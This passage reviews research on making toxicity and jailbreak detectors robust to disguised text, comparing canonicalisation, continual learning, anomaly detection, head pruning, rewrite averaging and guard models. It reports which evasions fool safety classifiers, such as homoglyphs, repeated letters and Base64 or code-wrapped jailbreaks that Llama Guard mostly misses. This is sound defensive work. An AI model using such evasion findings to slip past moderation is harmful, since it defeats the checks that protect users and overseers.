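Training on attacked toxic texts without matched harmless examples raised DistilBERT's false positive rate from 56% to 75%, as one would expect if the detector had partly learned to treat perturbed text as harmful. Adding a balanced set of harmless texts removed the increase. Detoxify shows the same pattern, with its false positive rate rising from 1.6% to 23.0%, but the test was probably very small. Those rates fit the set's 126 harmless tweets, not the 1,575 harmless comments named in the paper, so the number of false positives would have risen from two to 29.

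The dataset is also useful for testing existing systems, as long as it includes the harmless texts. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that Zhu and colleagues ran with GPT-3.5, missed 9% of the attacked Jigsaw comments but flagged 60% of the perturbed harmless ones. Llama Guard missed 77% of the attacked comments and flagged 3% of the harmless ones.

### The labour that remains

Automatic attacks still required annotators. To train the two classifiers used as filters, people judged about 3,400 texts for toxicity and 3,400 for naturalness, with three people on each text and a fourth to settle disagreements. Including the samples of 200, that makes about 26,000 judgments, compared with 19,505 for HateCheck. The automatic attacks produced 70 times as many texts, so they took far less human work per text, but not less in total. Zhu and colleagues call annotation expensive but do not report hours or pay.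 They also relied on the labels that people had given the original comments and tweets.

The ToxicTrap paper reports that running its recipes on a computer with one graphics processor took 72 hours for toxic texts and 743 hours for harmless ones, largely because harmless comments are far more numerous. Across all 25 recipes, the harmless texts yielded only about a ninth as many raw examples as the toxic texts. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 815 hours would cost about $2,400. The paper's table lists these times as totals for all 20 recipes, but its text describes one of them as an average. If both are averages per recipe, the cost would be about $49,000.

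Checking is hard to automate because a program that changes a text may also change its meaning. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful attacks that contractors had written by hand, and kept only the versions that still got past the detector. This produced 12,500 more training examples from about 1,500, but human labellers found an injury in only 21% of the new ones. Calabrese and colleagues' language models were more reliable, but an expert who checked 800 of the posts written for their test set found that 24% had the wrong label.

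People also have to recognise a new kind of attack before a program can copy it. All the recipes in TaeBench edit characters or replace words with similar ones, so they would not have produced the emoji attacks in HatemojiBuild. To decide what those attacks should look like, Kirk and colleagues searched Twitter for two weeks and sorted through 3,295 tweets.

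## Trials of alternatives to one dataset per attack

A team that needs weeks to recognise, collect and label each new disguise might accept a slightly less accurate detector to reduce this work. The alternatives differ most in what someone must know about a disguise before an alternative can work against it.

| Approach | Needed for a new disguise | Extra work on each text |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Labelled examples of it | None |
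| Canonicalisation | A rule that reverses it | Very little |
| Switching off part of the model | Texts that fool the detector | None |
| Rewriting the text and averaging the scores | Nothing specific | A language model writes several new versions |
| A large language model as the detector | Nothing specific | A much larger model reads the text |

They also differ in how well they handle disguises that nobody prepared them for, and in how much accuracy they lose on plain text.

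### Learning one disguise after another

Continual learning updates a detector as each new type of obfuscation appears, instead of retraining it on everything collected so far. But training on new examples can overwrite what the detector learned from old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Kang and colleagues simulated this by giving a BERT detector the nine DynEscape patterns one at a time, ending with the two prefixes. They compared plain sequential fine-tuning, their method DynDetect, and joint training on all nine patterns. The table shows accuracy at the end of the sequence.

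| Tested on | Sequential fine-tuning | DynDetect | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven patterns that alter words | 58.2% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Two prefixes | 91.8% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| All nine | 65.64% | 83.29% | 86.35% |

Sequential fine-tuning left the detector with almost nothing from the first seven patterns. A detector trained only on distractors averaged 55% on them.

DynDetect stores some texts from each earlier pattern and replays them during later updates. For a stored text x, let h_old(x) be the summary vector from the detector before the update, and h_new(x) the one from the detector in training. The error to minimise is

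L = L_label + L_keep, where L_keep = −log(h_old(x) · h_new(x)).

L_label is the usual penalty for wrong labels. If both vectors have length 1 and point in the same direction, their product is 1 and L_keep is zero. A product of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69. Training can therefore change how the detector represents a new disguise more freely than how it represents an old one.

DynDetect still forgets some earlier patterns. A third of the gap between DynDetect and joint training comes from repeated letters, where DynDetect scored 75% and joint training 84%. Kang and colleagues also tracked one insult whose letters had been swapped. DynDetect detected it after learning the swap pattern, the third in the sequence, but missed it again after learning the expert claim, the eighth.

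DynDetect averaged between 82.15% and 83.29% when trained on the patterns in four orders. Without L_keep, it scored 77.82% in the original order and 81% to 82% in the others, so keeping the vectors stable added 5.5 points in the original order and at most 1.5 in the rest. Even without L_keep, it beat sequential fine-tuning by 12 points in the original order, so most of its advantage probably comes from training again on the stored texts.

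DynDetect saves computation but not labelling. It used 2,584 labelled training texts for each pattern, the same as joint training. A team that repeated joint training after each new pattern would process 116,280 texts over the nine rounds, counting one pass through the data per round, compared with 23,256 new texts for DynDetect. With a model as small as BERT, a team could reasonably accept the extra computation to gain three points of accuracy. Continual learning makes more sense for a platform that has to delete most of its old posts, though DynDetect would still need to keep some.

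In *ContiGuard*, the successor to DynDetect, Kang and colleagues add information to the disguised text and train the detector to rely less on features of the disguise. They report that ContiGuard beats joint training, even though joint training uses all the data at every step. The added information, rather than learning in sequence, could explain the difference if the joint detector read only the original disguised text.

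They also report that existing continual-learning methods did worse than sequential fine-tuning. In the DynDetect experiment, however, all five methods adapted from other fields beat sequential fine-tuning, by 7 to 16 points. The ranking of these methods seems to depend on details of the experiment.

### Noticing a new attack

A team can't collect examples of a new attack until someone notices it. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates the spotting of new jailbreaks. The researchers trained its detector, a version of the small language model GPT-2, on 19,138 prompts in an hour and a half, using one consumer graphics card.

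The detector measures how far a prompt's vector h(x) lies from the average vectors μ_c of safe and unsafe training prompts:

d(x) = min over c of √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)].

Σ describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where they vary little. For a single feature with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. The detector flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

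In a test on ten styles of jailbreak, the detector flagged about 95% of 1,050 attacks. Judging by its published precision, it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At these rates, if one in every 1,000 prompts were a new attack, only about one in 37 flagged prompts would be an attack. The detector had learned what counts as unfamiliar partly from 17,176 other jailbreaks, and Yang and colleagues don't describe checking whether these overlapped with the ten test styles.

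After flagging the prompts, the researchers updated the detector on about 50 attacks of each style, one attack at a time. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The detector reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates and at most 38.

Fifty examples is far fewer than 2,584, but the tasks are not equally hard. Some jailbreaks put every request inside the same long text, so a detector only has to recognise that text. Two such styles needed two updates. Learning to detect prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took longer.

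Updating a detector only on attacks could also make it flag harmless prompts. For example, a detector that has seen 50 harmful prompts from the Zulu attack and no harmless ones in Zulu could learn to treat any Zulu prompt as harmful. The experiment would not reveal this, because every unfamiliar prompt was an attack and the 954 ordinary prompts came from the detector's usual kind of data.

On the ordinary prompts, the updated detector had an F1 score of about 85%, and no update changed it by more than 0.4 points. That is only about 5 points more than a detector would get by flagging every prompt. Since 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe, such a detector would score 80.3%, if the score refers to the unsafe class. Updating all the parameters instead of using LoRA gave 80.0% to 80.1% and perfect detection of the attacks, which is consistent with a detector that flagged nearly everything.

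Yang and colleagues also updated a single detector on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught 100% of the test prompts for each. But they tested it on each attack just after it had learned that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth. DynDetect's final scores are a stricter test of forgetting.

### Undoing the disguise

Canonicalisation tries to remove the disguise before the detector reads the text. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety detector with this defence, which does the following:

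1. Replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters.
2. Rejoins letters that someone has separated with spaces.
3. Shortens runs of repeated letters.
4. Turns digits and symbols that stand for letters back into letters.

It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. Under rules like these, "i d i o t", "idi0t" and "idiot" with a Cyrillic "о" all become "idiot". If c is the canonicalisation, F the detector, x a plain text and x′ its disguised form, then

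c(x′) = c(x) implies F(c(x′)) = F(c(x)).

If the rules completely reverse a disguise, any detector must give the disguised text and the original the same label, because it receives the same input for both. This requires no training on disguised examples. But it isn't guaranteed for partly reversed disguises, and the shared label can still be wrong.

Górski and colleagues attacked 520 Polish prompts in six ways. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Macro F1 was 0.496 on the original prompts. The table also shows how often the attack changed a label.

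| Attack | Macro F1, no defence | Macro F1, canonicalised | Labels changed, no defence | Labels changed, canonicalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing Polish accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
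| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Canonicalisation rules recovered 6.9 of the roughly nine points lost, and helped most with repeated letters. The detector had been trained on homoglyphs, digits for letters and missing accents, but not on repeated letters or added spaces, so the rules made up for some of the missing training. The original loss looks like overfitting to the attacks used in training, although the attacks may also differ in strength.

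Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the attacks and the rules that reverse them. A user could choose a look-alike that isn't on the list. The combined attack kept more than half of its effect, which suggests that the rules work less well on several disguises at once.

The test provides little evidence about harmless text, since 97% of the prompts concern crime and almost none are safe. Some false alarms seem likely because the rules are ambiguous. Reducing every double letter to a single one would turn "good" into "god", but leaving doubles alone would miss "idiiot". A "1" can stand for "i" or "l". On a multilingual platform, the homoglyph rule should ignore words written entirely in Cyrillic, or it would garble ordinary Russian.

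Rules like these could undo the repeated letters, many of the homoglyphs and some of the inserted symbols in the DynEscape patterns. Swapped or missing letters need a spelling corrector, which has to guess the intended word. Slang and added prefixes contain no misspelling to correct.

Some detectors may already canonicalise part of their input. On DynEscape's homoglyphs, the original version of Detoxify fell from 95% accuracy to 57%, but Kang and colleagues found that its multilingual version fell only from 92% to 83%. The BERT detector fine-tuned on homoglyphs scored slightly lower, at 81%. The multilingual version uses XLM-RoBERTa, whose tokenizer turns many stylised characters into ordinary letters before it splits a word. This may explain the smaller drop, but the model was also trained on much more text in other scripts.

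### Switching off attention heads

A developer can also change the model itself. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of a detector that an attack exploits. BERT has 144 attention heads, small components that each pass information between tokens. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured

ΔL = L(head off) − L(head on)

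on texts that had fooled the detector. If ΔL is negative, the detector makes less error without the head, so the head contributes to the attack's success. They then switched off the two worst heads permanently, with no retraining.

For comparison, they trained detectors on a mix of ordinary and attacked texts (augmentation). They also tried FGM, a form of adversarial training that shifts the token vectors in the direction that most increases the error. The table gives BERT's accuracy on Jigsaw's comments and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups.

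| Defence | Jigsaw, plain | Jigsaw, attacked | ToxiGen, plain | ToxiGen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.88% | 0.00% | 82.33% | 0.20% |
| Two heads off | 94.71% | 66.00% | 81.36% | 29.10% |
| FGM | 94.96% | 42.74% | 83.16% | 34.96% |
| Augmentation | 88.74% | 65.81% | 82.87% | 45.31% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two heads appears to protect as well as augmentation does, with almost no loss of accuracy on plain comments. But only 7.9% of these comments were toxic, so a detector that labelled everything harmless would be 92.1% accurate on the plain ones.

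Such a detector would also do well on the attacked comments. The attack made toxic comments look harmless and harmless ones look toxic, and it fooled BERT on 5,026 of 7,400 comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic to begin with, so at least 88% of the successful attacks were on harmless comments. If accuracy on attacked text was measured on the successful attacks, a detector that never flagged anything would beat every defence in the table.

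Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the suppressed heads mainly detect toxic text. They varied the share of toxic comments in the plain Jigsaw test, and the cost of switching off two heads in RoBERTa rose from 1.67 points of accuracy with 10% toxic comments to 36.88 points with 90%. If a is the loss of accuracy on toxic comments and b the loss on harmless ones, then

0.1a + 0.9b = 1.67 and 0.9a + 0.1b = 36.88,

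which gives a ≈ 41 and b ≈ −3. The detector missed about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about three fewer of every 100 harmless ones. For a platform trying to catch disguised insults, this is a very poor exchange, even though overall accuracy on the original mix of comments hardly changed.

On ToxiGen, augmentation was clearly more robust than turning heads off, and it slightly improved accuracy on plain text. RoBERTa gave the same ranking, with 58.89% on attacked text after augmentation and 29.78% with two heads off. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to the Jigsaw detectors' heavy dependence on one head, whereas the ToxiGen detectors spread the task over many. Another possible explanation is the large share of harmless comments among the Jigsaw attacks.

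The heads found on half of the attacked texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point. But both halves came from the same attack, which uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. In one example, it replaced "observations" with "terms". So the experiment doesn't show whether switching off these heads would help with misspellings or homoglyphs.

FGM needs no list of disguises, and it slightly raised accuracy on plain text for all four detectors. However, it was unstable on Jigsaw, where one more pass through the training data cut BERT's accuracy on attacked text from 43% to 11%.

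### Rewriting the text and averaging the scores

Misspellings, synonyms and rephrased sentences have little in common except that they preserve the meaning. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, build a defence on this. A language model writes N new versions of the text with the same meaning, and the detector scores all of them along with the original. The final score is the average:

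p̄ = (p_0 + p_1 + … + p_N) / (N + 1).

A disguise that fools the detector in the original wording may not survive the rewriting, so it affects only one of the N + 1 scores. If μ is the detector's average score over texts with this meaning, σ the standard deviation of those scores, and δ the distance from μ to the threshold, Chai and colleagues prove that

P(correct label) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²).

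For example, if σ and δ are both 0.2, the guarantee is 80% with four rewrites and 90% with nine. But the proof assumes the scores are independent, and a detector is likely to make similar mistakes on similar texts. It also requires μ to be on the correct side of the threshold. If the detector scores most wordings of an insult too low, adding rewrites makes the mistake more likely.

The defence was tested on three datasets of hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The table gives the attack success rate for tweets labelled as rumours or non-rumours.

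| Detector | Character edits | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT after a language model cleans the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| BERT with averaged rewrites | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five detectors with averaged rewrites | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

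Most of the gain for a single detector came from having a language model clean the text once, which is canonicalisation without fixed rules. Averaging several rewrites improved results slightly further on three attacks but did worse on rephrasing. Using five detectors reduced the success rate of the mixed attack much more, from 31.9% to 19.7%.

Their full system, ARHOCD, also weights each score. It tends to give less weight to a rewrite on which the five detectors disagree, and to a detector whose scores vary a lot between rewrites. A small neural network learns the exact weights. Training alternates between the detectors and this network, on separate data, so that the network doesn't learn the weights from scores on texts the detectors were trained on.

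Chai and colleagues trained ARHOCD on character edits, synonyms and rephrasing, then tested it on a mixed attack left out of training. The mixed attack succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the attacks used in training. The gap is small, but the mixed attack also alters important words at several levels, so its edits were probably not all new. As with ToxicTrap in Bespalov and colleagues' experiment, the attack may have been new mainly in how it chose and combined edits. All the detectors were also tested on the same attacked tweets, so the attacker didn't adapt to ARHOCD.

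For a fairer comparison, Chai and colleagues gave the rival methods the same five detectors and several versions of each text. The best rival then let through 15.1% of the held-out attacks (this figure is from their table; their text gives 15.4%). With a simpler weighting scheme, ARHOCD let through 15.3%. Rewriting the texts and combining detectors therefore seem to matter more than the elaborate weighting. Adversarial training still helped, since accuracy under the held-out attack fell from 82.9% to 79.3% without it.

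The rumour results may not hold for insults. A language model can change every word of a rumour and keep its claim, but it might soften "idiot" into something that isn't toxic. Chai and colleagues chose an openly available Llama model because many advanced models refuse to handle harmful text. Their attack success rates also don't measure how often the system would flag harmless posts. That is a particular concern with several detectors, because Salman and colleagues' any-vote spam ensemble raised many false alarms.

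The method also takes a lot of computation. Before the platform can decide on a post, a language model has to rewrite it four times, and five detectors have to score all five versions, for a total of 25 scores.

### Detectors that read characters, and large language models

A detector that works with characters instead of subword tokens may recognise part of a misspelled word without canonicalisation, and even a very simple model can do this. Górski and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features passed through the function σ, on words and runs of three to five characters. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. On the undisguised Polish prompts, its macro F1 was 0.462, compared with 0.496 for their neural detector.

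The three-character runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot". "Idiiot" keeps two of them, "idiot" with a Cyrillic "о" keeps one, and "idoit" keeps none, so how much these runs help depends on the disguise. More powerful character-level models can learn similarities that don't rely on exact matches, but Perspective's byte-level model still had to be fine-tuned on text with replaced letters to recover its accuracy.

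Large language models have seen many more unusual spellings than a detector's training set could contain. Kang and colleagues report that on DynEscape in 2024, ChatGPT got 76% right on homoglyphs and 75% on repeated letters, while OpenAI's specialised moderation service got 51% and 52%. But with a distractor in front of the text, ChatGPT got 50% and the service got 81%. Over all nine patterns, ChatGPT averaged 61% and the service 63%. Much newer models may do better, especially on distractors, which leave the words themselves spelled normally.

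A large model trained specifically as a detector can still have narrow coverage. Yang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts, and it flagged 72% of them. It flagged 50% of the same prompts when they were placed inside program-like instructions, 20% inside computer code and 12% when they were encoded in Base64. People can't normally read Base64 without decoding it, so the Base64 result is weak evidence about how well the model detects misspelled insults.

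Large models are also much slower. Yang and colleagues timed Llama Guard against their GPT-2 detector. The last column scales their times up to a million prompts processed one at a time.

| Detector | Parameters | Memory for training | Time per prompt | Time per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | 137 million | 1.3 GB | 0.01 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Llama Guard, small | 1 billion | 4.0 GB | 0.25 seconds | 69 hours |
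| Llama Guard, large | 8 billion | 27.1 GB | 1.10 seconds | 306 hours |

At an assumed $3 an hour for a computer with a graphics processor, processing a million prompts would cost about $8 with AdaptiveGuard, $210 with the smaller Llama Guard and $920 with the larger one. Processing many prompts at once would reduce all three costs. Running the larger Llama Guard on a few million prompts would cost less than the first week of annotation for HatemojiBuild, which would have cost roughly £5,600, but a large platform would reach that number of texts very quickly.

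A platform could use a small detector for most texts and send only the doubtful ones to a large model. Borderline scores are a poor way to choose them, because Biswas found that detectors often gave missed attacks very low scores. AdaptiveGuard's measure of unfamiliarity might work better. If it flagged 3.5% of a million ordinary prompts, the larger Llama Guard could check those in about 11 hours, compared with 306 hours for all million. Yang and colleagues used the flags only to update their detector, so this combination still needs testing, including on lightly misspelled insults, which AdaptiveGuard may not flag as unfamiliar.
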